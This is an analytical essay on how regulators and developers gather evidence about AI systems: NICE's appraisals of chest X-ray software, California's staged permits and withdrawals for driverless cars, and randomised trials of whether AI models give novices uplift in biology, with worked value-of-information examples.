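NICE reached the opposite verdict in 2023 on software that analyses chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer in patients referred by their GP. NICE's current list covers 13 products. It found no evidence comparing the accuracy of clinicians who used the software with that of clinicians working alone in these patients. The software might cause clinicians to miss cancers or to send healthy people for unnecessary CT scans, which could overload the scanners. It might even increase the time staff spend on each X-ray.

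This was one of the two assessments in which the academic team could only specify a model. Because the team could not estimate the net health effect, it could not calculate the value of further research either. The committee concluded that clinicians should not use the software to make decisions until more evidence was available. Hospitals that already had it could keep using it only under a suitable evaluation and alongside clinician review. Any funding had to come from companies, research funding or sources outside the core NHS budget.

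A clinician also reviews the X-rays, but this offers less protection than it does in contouring, where the reviewer can see the organ on the scan and correct the outline. If both the software and the clinician miss a faint tumour, it may not be found for months.

NICE asked, among other things, whether the software shortened the time to a CT scan and a diagnosis. A randomised trial has since addressed that question, analysing 93,326 X-rays from five NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*). The software was available throughout, and on randomly chosen days it also moved X-rays with suspicious findings up the queue for a specialist to read.

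Reports arrived sooner on those days, after a median of 34 hours instead of 47. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days either way. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The CT result is fairly precise, and is hard to reconcile with a reduction of more than about 7% in the typical wait. The diagnosis result is less certain because only 558 patients had lung cancer. It is compatible with anything from a 17% reduction to a 16% increase in the time to diagnosis.

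The researchers suggest that hospitals lacked the capacity to act on the faster reports. In an earlier study, some of them found that having a radiographer read X-rays immediately and send patients for a same-day CT scan cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. In the AI trial, only 172 of 13,347 CT scans took place on the same day as the X-ray.

The trial leaves NICE's question about accuracy open, because the software was available in both groups. In 53 of the 558 cancers, the software had marked the X-ray as abnormal when the radiology report was normal, and these patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis. Some might have benefited if clinicians had followed the software's result. But the software and the radiology reports disagreed on 30% of all X-rays, and when experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements, they found nothing to act on in about four-fifths.

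Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir, NICE's principal scientific adviser for AI, has said that companies do not always need randomised trials to win a positive recommendation. In Citeline's *Companies Must Establish A ‘Realistic Value Proposition’ For AI Products, NICE Says*, Ní Ghuidhir asked instead for robust evidence "comparing AI to ground truth". Such comparisons can show whether software identifies tumours correctly, but they could not have shown that faster reports would leave the wait for a scan unchanged.

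The trial's design also suggests that research on software can continue after adoption, which seemed doubtful for the heart device. Hospitals can switch a software feature on and off by the day at little cost, so a trial is still possible once the software is in general use, if hospitals agree to take part.

Use of the software spread despite NICE's recommendation for more research. The government had already announced a £21 million fund for diagnostic AI, partly for chest X-rays, and NICE expected evaluations at the funded hospitals to help fill gaps in the evidence. By June 2026, half of the NHS trusts in England had such tools. In *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care promised £20 million to bring this "proven technology" to all trusts by 2029. In the department's early data, clinicians analysed scans in an average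 of four days, compared with eight days previously for the most complex cases. That comparison has no control group, and the trial had shown three months earlier that a faster report does not necessarily lead to a faster diagnosis.

The trial tested the tools only for setting priorities, whereas the government describes them as a second pair of eyes for radiologists, so the trial does not show that the whole programme is a mistake. But an "only in research" verdict can protect later patients only if the appraisal body controls adoption. NICE advised on how hospitals should use and pay for the software, but ministers had a separate budget.

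### Products that change after the verdict

*An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) includes a clearly identifiable product among the conditions that make drug-style approval workable. A drug is the same molecule years after its approval, but a developer can change AI software remotely while hospitals are using it, so the software may not meet that condition.

NICE commissioned a study of this problem from its Decision Support Unit, a group of universities that advises it on methods. The unit's *Review of evaluation challenges for novel AI technologies (‘Frontier AI’)* explains that NICE had mostly appraised fixed algorithms but expected to deal with general-purpose models soon. The report came out in February 2026, and its recommendations do not bind NICE.

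*Frontier Artificial Intelligence and Health Technology Assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as any AI technology whose effects depend strongly on how a hospital sets it up and which changes meaningfully after deployment. Its main example is an assistant built into electronic patient records. The assistant's effects depend on which data it can access, whether a clinician must approve its output, and whether it can trigger further actions. The supplier can also change its behaviour without changing the product's name.

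Medical practice and rival treatments change around any product, but AI products themselves also change, sometimes without a new version number. This "intervention instability" leads to "evidence decay", in which good evidence stops applying because the system it describes has changed. A review every three years may therefore come too late after a major update, or be unnecessary if little has changed.

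Evidence arrives slowly by comparison. Patients began taking part in the chest X-ray trial in July 2023, and the results appeared in March 2026. The trial tested version 4.0 of a product called qXR, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*. NICE's recommendations list qXR and its competitors by name and manufacturer, without version numbers.

The ten-year example with invented numbers shows how product updates can reduce the value of evidence. The two-year study was worth 3,200 QALYs because its results added an average of 400 a year for the remaining eight years. Suppose an update makes the product as uncertain as it was at the start. If the update comes three years after the results, the study is worth 1,200 QALYs, and if it comes after one year, 400. Where approval would prevent the study, waiting for the results loses 400 QALYs over the first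 two years, so restricting the product to research is better only if the results stay valid for more than a year. The assumption is extreme, since a new version usually has much in common with the old one, but the example shows that frequent updates weaken the case for waiting as well as the case for research.

Hill and colleagues make 12 recommendations, several of which aim to keep evidence relevant for longer. NICE would tie each verdict to a specific version, configuration and use, and specify in advance which changes would trigger a review. Developers would submit a plan for future updates, explaining how they would test them and inform users, which the medical-device field already calls a "predetermined change control plan". The plan would still allow updates, but it would make it harder for one to change the product without anyone reassessing the evidence.

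They also want NICE to assess the software together with the people who use it, because staff training and supervision affect the results. If the software is updated often, NICE could recommend it on condition that it is monitored and that explicit stop criteria (conditions for ending its use) are agreed in advance.

The team also ranked its recommendations by how easily NICE could adopt them:

| Feasibility | Recommendations |
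|---|---|
| High, near-term | Justify what the AI is compared with; include updates and continuing costs in economic models; assess the software and its users together; disclose limits and intended use |
| Moderate, after some development | Tie verdicts to a version and configuration; plan how evidence will transfer to the NHS; use conditional verdicts with monitoring and stop criteria; add a short AI checklist |
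| Lower, longer-term | Require a precise specification of the system; require change plans; count the full cost of installation and maintenance; build up NICE's own expertise |

The measures that deal most directly with changing products are in the lower two groups, and they depend on each other. NICE can hardly tie a verdict to a configuration without a precise specification of it, but the report puts specifications in the group that will take longest. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that some of the oversight needed after a recommendation may fall outside NICE's remit.

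### When the promised evidence does not arrive

Conditional approval relies on someone finishing the research. Lovell and colleagues point out that the company traditionally bears the financial risk until it has good evidence, while early approval shifts that risk to NHS patients, who lose other care if the tool turns out to be poor value.

Companies may not always collect the evidence they agree to provide. Earlier reviews of NICE's data agreements for drugs found widespread non-compliance, and the quality of the evidence varied widely. The agreements for devices and software specify in more detail what companies should collect, but they include no agreed quality standards, and the only clear penalty for poor data is a greater chance of a negative verdict. Public funding is also short. By May 2025, a single round had supported seven projects. NICE had published 21 early assessments by then,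 and evidence collection was not complete for any of them.

The main sanction is to withdraw the guidance. NICE wrote in its contouring recommendations that it "may" do so if companies failed to meet the conditions, but in its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring* it wrote that it "will". More recent guidance on AI tools that detect broken bones is stricter about use. NICE says hospitals can use four products only if the companies are generating the planned evidence. The period is two years, according to pharmaphorum's *AIs can be used for fracture detection, says NICE*. NICE limited a fifth product to research.

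US drug regulators can go further. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA often orders companies to run more trials after approval and can take a drug off the market. It also grants some drugs "accelerated approval" based on early signs of benefit, on condition that the company runs a trial to confirm the benefit.

In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Congress also required companies to report progress about every six months and gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. NICE, by contrast, checks that agreements are in place up to six months after it publishes an evidence plan. Starting the study first would suit AI tools, since a company can often recruit hospitals and begin collecting data before general release.

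The choice between approval with research and "only in research" can depend on how likely the study is to be finished. In the ten-year example without an irrecoverable cost, approval with research yields 5,200 QALYs if the study is finished and 2,000 if it never is, compared with 4,800 and zero for "only in research". Approval with research is therefore always better if the chance of completion is the same under both. But a company that cannot sell its product generally has more reason to finish the study. If the chance of completion after approval is 50% (again an invented number), approval with research yields 3,600 QALYs on average, and restricting the product to research is better if that raises the chance above 75%.

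Drug companies also have a reason to cooperate beyond the product under review. Carpenter and Ezell observe that these companies earn much of their profit from new drugs, so they want to stay on good terms with the regulator that will decide on the next one. A small firm with a single AI tool has less at stake, particularly when NICE's approval brings no guaranteed funding. The largest AI developers release new models several times a year, so a regulator with the power to delay the next release could put considerable pressure on them. If the regulator lacks that power, a developer that promised studies to regain access to a market has little reason to finish them once its model is back on sale.

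## Driverless cars under staged permits in California

California can take a company's driverless cars off the road within days. Two state agencies let companies onto public roads in steps, collect data at each step, and can reverse any of them. They withdrew Cruise's permission in October 2023, and the state barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. The regulators can also count outcomes (crashes, injuries and deaths), which is unusual for AI systems.

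### How a company moves up

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car can use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) then decides whether the company can carry paying passengers in it, as the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains.

The California DMV issues permits in three stages. A company first tests its cars with a trained driver at the wheel, then tests them with nobody in the driver's seat, and finally applies for "deployment", or general use. Since April 2026, companies have had to drive 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

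The company must also submit a safety case, which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department must approve a complete application if the company's testing satisfies the department that there is no such risk. The company does not have to show that its cars are safer than human drivers.

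Each permit specifies where, when and in what conditions the cars can drive. A company must apply again and drive another 25,000 test miles if it wants to add an area, type of road or model of car, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Ordinary software updates are not on the list of changes that need a new application, although an update can change how every car in the fleet drives.

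The CPUC runs four programmes. Companies can carry passengers with or without a safety driver, and in each case they start with a pilot with free rides before they can charge fares. For driverless service, they must also submit a plan for protecting passengers, for example from hostile people outside the car. The commissioners vote on a company's first application to charge for driverless rides, and staff can approve later expansions.

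CPUC's first permits were narrow. In 2022 it let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides in 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets. TaxiPoint's *FULLY AUTONOMOUS FARE PAYING TAXIS ARRIVE* reported that the cars could drive only between 10pm and 6am, at up to 30 miles per hour, and never in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 CPUC allowed both Cruise and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, to run paid services in the city around the clock. Waymo has since expanded to Los Angeles, San José and, in August 2026, further parts of Northern and Southern California.

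This resembles "approval with research", except that the regulators expand general use gradually. A dangerous fault can do much less harm in a fleet of 30 cars than in a fleet of 3,000 before anyone notices it.

### What companies must report

For several years the state required less safety data from companies after approving their cars for commercial use, just as the cars began to carry more people. Companies testing their cars had to report every crash and every time the automated system disengaged. Commercial deployment permits required neither, according to a briefing by SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency.

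The 2026 rules close much of this gap. A company with a deployment permit must give the DMV its crash reports and quarterly figures for miles driven and for cars that became stuck on the road. It must also keep, for three years, the sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. Police officers can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to pass it on to the DMV, or 24 if the officer considered the driving dangerous. After an incident, the DMV can ask for video and the software's version number.

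The CPUC separately collects quarterly data on the service, such as where trips begin and end. The DMV's new mileage reports are among the most useful changes because estimating a crash rate requires both the number of crashes and the miles driven.

### Two withdrawals

The DMV can suspend a permit or tighten its limits by cutting the number of cars, closing off an area or type of road, shortening the hours, or requiring a safety driver. It usually gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning that severe injury is substantially likely if the cars keep operating until an investigation is complete. A company can demand a hearing, but an immediate restriction stays in force in the meantime.

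Cruise lost its permission to run driverless cars after a single crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, having concluded that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not shown officials the full video of the crash, which Cruise disputed.

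The suspension came less than 11 weeks after CPUC approved round-the-clock service. A DMV suspension also automatically suspends a company's permission to carry passengers, and CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists even Cruise's permit for rides with a safety driver as suspended. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

The DMV's charge of misrepresentation matters for the value of evidence because companies produce nearly all the data the DMV relies on, and a regulator that cannot trust them has little to gain from asking for more. Misrepresenting safety information remains a ground for immediate suspension under the 2026 rules.

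Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November 2026, the date given in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Route 280. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

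Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets too. The company had now halted freeway rides in California over safety problems twice in 2026, according to Potter (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its cars continued to operate on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026).

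*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the order covers two permits, one for deployment and one for driverless testing. Waymo can presumably still test on freeways with a driver, which would make the verdict there close to "only in research". To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must submit data showing how it has fixed the problem. The rules set no minimum period or mileage for this.

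### How many miles show that a car is safe

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at the think tank RAND, examined in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their simplest case assumes that nobody dies during the test. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, the company must drive far enough that cars with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of avoiding any deaths:

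e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) ÷ r ≈ 3.0 ÷ r

Americans suffered about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The required distance would rise to about 435 million miles if one person died during the test, and to about 578 million if two did.

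Even then, the company would have shown only that its cars are no more deadly than human drivers. Showing a modest improvement, such as 10% fewer deaths, would take much longer, because the cars would have to drive about 25 billion miles before the difference was too large to put down to chance. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 271 deaths and the cars about 244. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

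California's 50,000 test miles provide almost no information about deaths, since human drivers cause about one every 92 million miles. The tests can expose frequent faults, such as cars stalling at junctions. For rarer faults, the DMV has to rely on the engineering and simulation evidence in the safety case.

That other evidence changes how much the miles can prove. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher objected that Kalra and Paddock ignored everything known about a car except its mileage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is either five times safer than a human driver or twice as dangerous, and that it drives 100 million miles without a death. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now be 88% sure the car is the safer kind, while someone who was initially 90% sure should now be 98% sure. The researcher added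 that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that much depends on how confident people were before the driving began.

### What 270 million miles show about injuries and deaths

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles, close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation. Over those miles, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Waymo's own analysis, which Fortune reported.

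For injuries, this is a lot of data. Suppose that human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance (an invented number) and Waymo's cars had 180. Chance could plausibly put the second figure anywhere from about 155 to 208, so the reduction would be between 79% and 85%. Chance can't explain a gap this large, although a poor comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers could.

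The same miles provide much less evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about 2.9 deaths over 270 million miles. If Waymo's cars also reduced deaths by 82%, the expected number would be about 0.5. The chance of seeing at most one death would then be 90%, but it would still be 21% if the cars were no safer than human drivers. Even zero deaths would fall just short of showing, with 95% confidence, that the cars beat the national rate, though it would make it very unlikely that they are twice as deadly as human drivers.

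The national rate may also be the wrong benchmark, because it includes rural highways, where crashes are more often fatal than on city streets. If the right figure for Waymo's routes were 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, the company would need about 600 million miles without a death.

The injury figure also depends on the comparison group. Human averages include drunk drivers and old cars with few safety features, so a driverless car can beat them without being safer than a sober person in a new car. Many minor human crashes also go unreported, while a driverless car records everything, which would make driverless cars look worse unless analysts corrected for it. Each correction requires judgement, and in this case the company made those judgements about its own product. The DMV's crash and mileage data should let outsiders check the basic counts for California, but they would still have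 to choose which human drivers are comparable.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a fleet had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on 99% of its miles and twice as many on the remaining 1%. Its overall reduction would still be 82%. The construction closures could be such a weakness. Waymo's good average is compatible with the DMV's finding of an imminent hazard, and only the DMV's finding bears directly on whether the cars should use freeways.

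The arithmetic also treats each mile as an independent trial, which is more reasonable for human drivers than for a fleet, because cars running the same software can easily make the same strange mistake at the same roadworks. San Diego's transit agency, which objected to Waymo's latest expansion, cited the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco as an example of how the cars could shut down and block streets. A faulty update could affect thousands of cars at once, and mileage under older software would give little warning of it. Other AI systems may cause harms too rare or too large for anyone to learn about from experience.

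### The cost of waiting for near-perfect cars

If only large-scale driving can prove that the cars are safe, regulators have to allow it before they have proof. In 2017, Kalra and another RAND researcher, David Groves, estimated what would happen if regulators waited. They modeled road deaths under three policies, which would allow the cars into general use once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Their report, *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, describes 500 scenarios that vary in how soon the cars arrive, how fast they improve and how quickly people adopt them.

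Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reported that the 10% policy saved more lives than waiting over the first 15 years in nearly all conditions, and over 30 years in every combination the researchers explored. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths over 30 years. At best, it led to about as many deaths as the 10% policy.

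These results rest partly on the assumption that the cars improve sooner if they are on the road sooner. The following example shows how much this matters, using invented numbers for everything except the death toll. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes an official who put US road deaths at 35,200 in a single year. If driverless cars replaced a tenth of driving, evenly spread, they would save 352 lives a year when 10% safer than people and 3,168 when 90% safer. In this example, cars in general use stay 10% safer for ten years and then become 90% safer.

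| How long cars take to become 90% safer without general use | Lives saved by releasing them now | Delay from a public backlash that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3,520 | About 13 months |
| 20 years | 35,200 | About 11 years |

If the company learns just as much from private testing, early release saves 3,520 lives, all in the first ten years. If general use halves the time needed, the gain is ten times larger. In the first case, a bad crash that kept improved cars off the roads for just over a year would cancel the benefit. In the second, early release would still save lives overall even if the first cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers. Claxton and colleagues accept the same trade-off for medical treatments.

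How much companies learn from the general use of driverless cars is therefore a central question, but neither agency has to estimate it. A larger fleet meets more unusual situations. But a company can also learn from driving with safety drivers, and Waymo's repeated trouble with construction zones shows that encountering a fault does not guarantee a quick repair.

Kalra's earlier result also complicates the policy of releasing cars when they are 10% safer, because confirming a 10% reduction in the death rate would take about 25 billion miles of driving. A regulator would have to infer the improvement from injuries, less serious incidents and simulations, and accept that some cars it approved would turn out to be less safe than human drivers. This makes the power to withdraw permission more important.

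### Which of the seven questions the regulators answer

California's rules answer some of the questions that Claxton and colleagues ask about health technologies, but the two agencies do not calculate the value of evidence.

| Question | How the agencies deal with it |
|---|---|
| Is the expected net effect positive? | The DMV asks explicitly about risk, but does not weigh it against crashes avoided |
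| Are there irrecoverable costs? | Implicit in small early fleets and quick restrictions |
| Is more research worthwhile? | Implicit in fixed test mileages |
| Can research continue after approval? | Explicit in the reporting duties |
| Will other uncertainties resolve with time? | Not addressed |
| Are the benefits of research greater than its costs? | Not addressed |
| Are the benefits of approving now greater than what approval gives up? | Not addressed, though RAND's model compares early and late release |

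The agencies handle post-approval research best, because they attach data collection to the permit and can act on the results within days. Deaths and injuries during the learning period cannot be undone, but a small fleet limits their number.

The permit decision leaves out other losses. San Diego's transit agency and its taxi committee argued that Waymo would take business from taxis. If taxi firms closed and the state later withdrew Waymo's permit, taxi service might not return. According to the CPUC, its staff ruled that the objection concerned broader policy and could not affect the application.

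The fixed mileages are a crude substitute for calculating the value of research. A company planning 30 cars and one planning 3,000 must drive the same 50,000 miles at each stage, although the larger fleet affects many more people. Tying the evidence required to fleet size would bring the permits closer to the method used in health technology assessment.

The DMV also has no duty to estimate the harm a restriction could cause. Some passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway now travel with human drivers. If Waymo's cars are safer than people on freeways despite their trouble with construction zones, some of those passengers will be hurt in crashes that the cars would have avoided, and incident reports will not link their injuries to the ban.

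## Randomised trials of whether AI helps novices with biology

To study whether AI models help people make biological weapons, developers and researchers run uplift trials, experiments that compare people with and without AI help on the same task. Governments can't learn this from real attacks the way California's regulators learn from crashes, because each crash does limited harm while one successful attack could kill thousands.

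Frontier AI has been tested in randomised trials. OpenAI published a biology trial with 100 participants in January 2024, and in 2025 a non-profit called Active Site ran another with 153 novices in a working laboratory. Other researchers have run randomised trials of AI in education, programming and political persuasion. But the biology trials randomise only access to a model. Nobody can randomise attacks or deaths, so someone has to judge what a result on a harmless task implies about attacks and deaths.

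### Trials of written plans

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered written questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Outside experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, scores averaged 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects.

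Anthropic has reported smaller trials in its system cards, which describe how it tested each new Claude model. In the trial for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, two groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had the model with its safeguards removed. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists such trials only for Anthropic, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study the year before.

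Anthropic's next trials used biologists with doctorates, so they did not measure whether AI helps novices. Participants wrote a protocol for a difficult virology task, and graders checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably ruin the real procedure.

| Model tested | People using the model | Days allowed | Average critical failures | Average that Anthropic would treat as notable |
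|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.8 | Below 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 | Below 1.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 | Below 1.8 |

People using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had registered in advance that a ratio above 2, or an average below 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal, so the ratio fell just short. In February 2026, after consulting experts, Anthropic lowered the failure threshold to 1.8 because it decided this better reflected the obstacles in a real laboratory. Two months later, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, which would have met the old threshold but not the new one. The change is defensible, because a protocol with four critical failures would not work. But researchers fix the endpoints of drug trials in advance so that they can't choose a standard that suits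 the result, and changing a threshold between trials weakens this protection.

The groups were also too small for close comparisons between models. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than those using its predecessor, perhaps because they had one less day. Anthropic does not say in the Mythos Preview card whether it randomly assigned people to the groups.

Anthropic's more recent cards contain fewer controlled comparisons. In June 2026, Anthropic compared seven chemists using Claude Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet, but all five three-person teams in its biology trial had the model. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied on experts' ratings and a planning exercise. Seven of nine participants said after the exercise that the task would be impossible without the model, but this couldn't be checked because nobody attempted it that way.

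### A trial in a laboratory

A written plan leaves out the manual skill that laboratory work requires. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial, which tested that skill. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

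The main endpoint was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the internet group reached the step. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data,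 so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Outside forecasters also expected more successes and a larger effect than the trial found. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a strong forecasting record (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Nobody had a trial to check the experts' estimates for the heart device against.

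The trial also showed that participants' opinions about whether AI helps them can be unreliable. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it helped. This is a reason to be cautious about the Mythos 5.1 exercise, where participants judged how they would have done without the model.

Many people attributed the weak result to a lack of hands-on skill, which text can't easily teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, they examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one core task. The original analysis counted 56 people as passing a planning step that requires only a computer, but only 29 went on to use an approach that could have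 worked. Twelve of those 29 completed the task. The models had often given wrong advice, and the team found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

Their analysis weakens the case for applying the 2025 result to current models. It does not establish how much current models would help, because the 29 who planned correctly may also have been better than average at laboratory work.

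### Task success as a surrogate endpoint

A surrogate endpoint is a result that researchers measure in place of the outcome they care about, usually because that outcome is too slow, rare or dangerous to measure. Cancer researchers often measure whether a drug shrinks tumours because it takes years to find out whether patients live longer. A drug can shrink tumours without extending life, for instance if its side effects are severe. Researchers find out how far they can trust the surrogate by comparing it with survival in trials that measured both.

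In an uplift trial, task success is a surrogate for harm, and no trial will ever measure both. Several things have to happen between the two:

| Step towards harm | Can a trial test whether AI helps? |
|---|---|
| A person writes a workable plan | Yes, as Anthropic's trials do |
| The person completes the separate laboratory tasks | Yes, with harmless materials, as Active Site did |
| The person equips a laboratory, obtains materials and combines the tasks into one project | Partly, but Active Site left this out |
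| The person succeeds with a dangerous agent | No, because the experiment itself could cause the harm |
| Somebody with the means decides to attack | No, because researchers can't assign malicious intent |
| The attack goes undetected and kills people | No |

Results differ even for the steps that researchers can test. In the same month as the Active Site results, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and better even than experts. The study used eight sets of questions and exercises, with ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 from technical ones. A regulator who saw only this study would conclude that AI helps novices a great deal, but might conclude that it helps them little after seeing only the laboratory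 trial. Anthropic gave a similar warning about its own trials in the Opus 4.5 card, saying that written protocols "may correlate poorly to real-world execution".

A laboratory trial measures something closer to the real outcome than a written test does, but it can still mislead. It overstates the danger if most would-be attackers would fail at a later step anyway, and understates it if AI helps most with steps outside the laboratory. The teams that tested Mythos 5 reported that it helped least with acquisition and production, although they had no comparison group.

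To estimate expected deaths from task success, someone has to judge the probability of each untested step, with far less experience to draw on than the heart device's experts had.

### What one trial is worth

This example uses invented numbers to calculate what an uplift trial is worth. A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model gives material uplift to would-be attackers. It can release the model openly, without safeguards against biological misuse, or release a guarded version that blocks dangerous requests along with some legitimate research. Open release is worth 10 if there is no uplift and −60 if there is. Guarded release is worth 7 either way.

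Without a trial, open release has an average value of −4 (80% × 10 − 20% × 60), so the developer should choose the guarded version. If it knew the truth, it would release openly in 80% of cases and keep the safeguards in the rest, for an average of 9.4. Perfect information is therefore worth 2.4.

A trial that finds uplift would not change the decision, because the developer already prefers the guarded version. The trial has value only if a negative result could justify open release, which requires lowering the chance of uplift below about 4.3%. Whether a negative result can do that depends mainly on the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting uplift that exists. The table assumes a 5% chance that the trial finds uplift when there is none.

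| Power of the trial | Chance of uplift after a negative result | Value of open release after a negative result | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 14.4% | −0.1 | 0 |
| 73% | 6.6% | 5.4 | 0 |
| 80% | 5.0% | 6.5 | 0 |
| 95% | 1.3% | 9.1 | 1.61 |

Many drug trials aim for 80% power, but a trial with that power would be worth nothing here. Even after a negative result, which would occur 80% of the time, open release would be worth only 6.5, compared with 7 for the guarded version. With 95% power, the trial would be negative 77% of the time, and open release would then be worth about 2.1 more than the guarded version, so the trial would be worth 1.61 on average. The trial has value only if its power exceeds about 83%.

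The first two rows use power figures that Hong and colleagues calculated after their trial. Because only 6.6% of people succeeded without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%). With the example's payoffs, a negative result from such a trial would not justify removing a developer's safeguards. By a rough calculation, a trial with a 95% chance of detecting a tripling would need more than twice as many participants.

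A developer could also get more from a trial, without recruiting more participants, by accepting a higher rate of false alarms. The usual 5% limit protects health systems from buying drugs that do not work. In this example, a false alarm means keeping unnecessary safeguards, which loses only 3, whereas removing necessary ones loses 67. If the developer accepted a 20% false-alarm rate, so that weaker signs of uplift counted as a positive result, a trial designed for 80% power at the 5% limit would have about 95% power (for a standard one-sided test). The trial would then be worth 1.25 instead of nothing.

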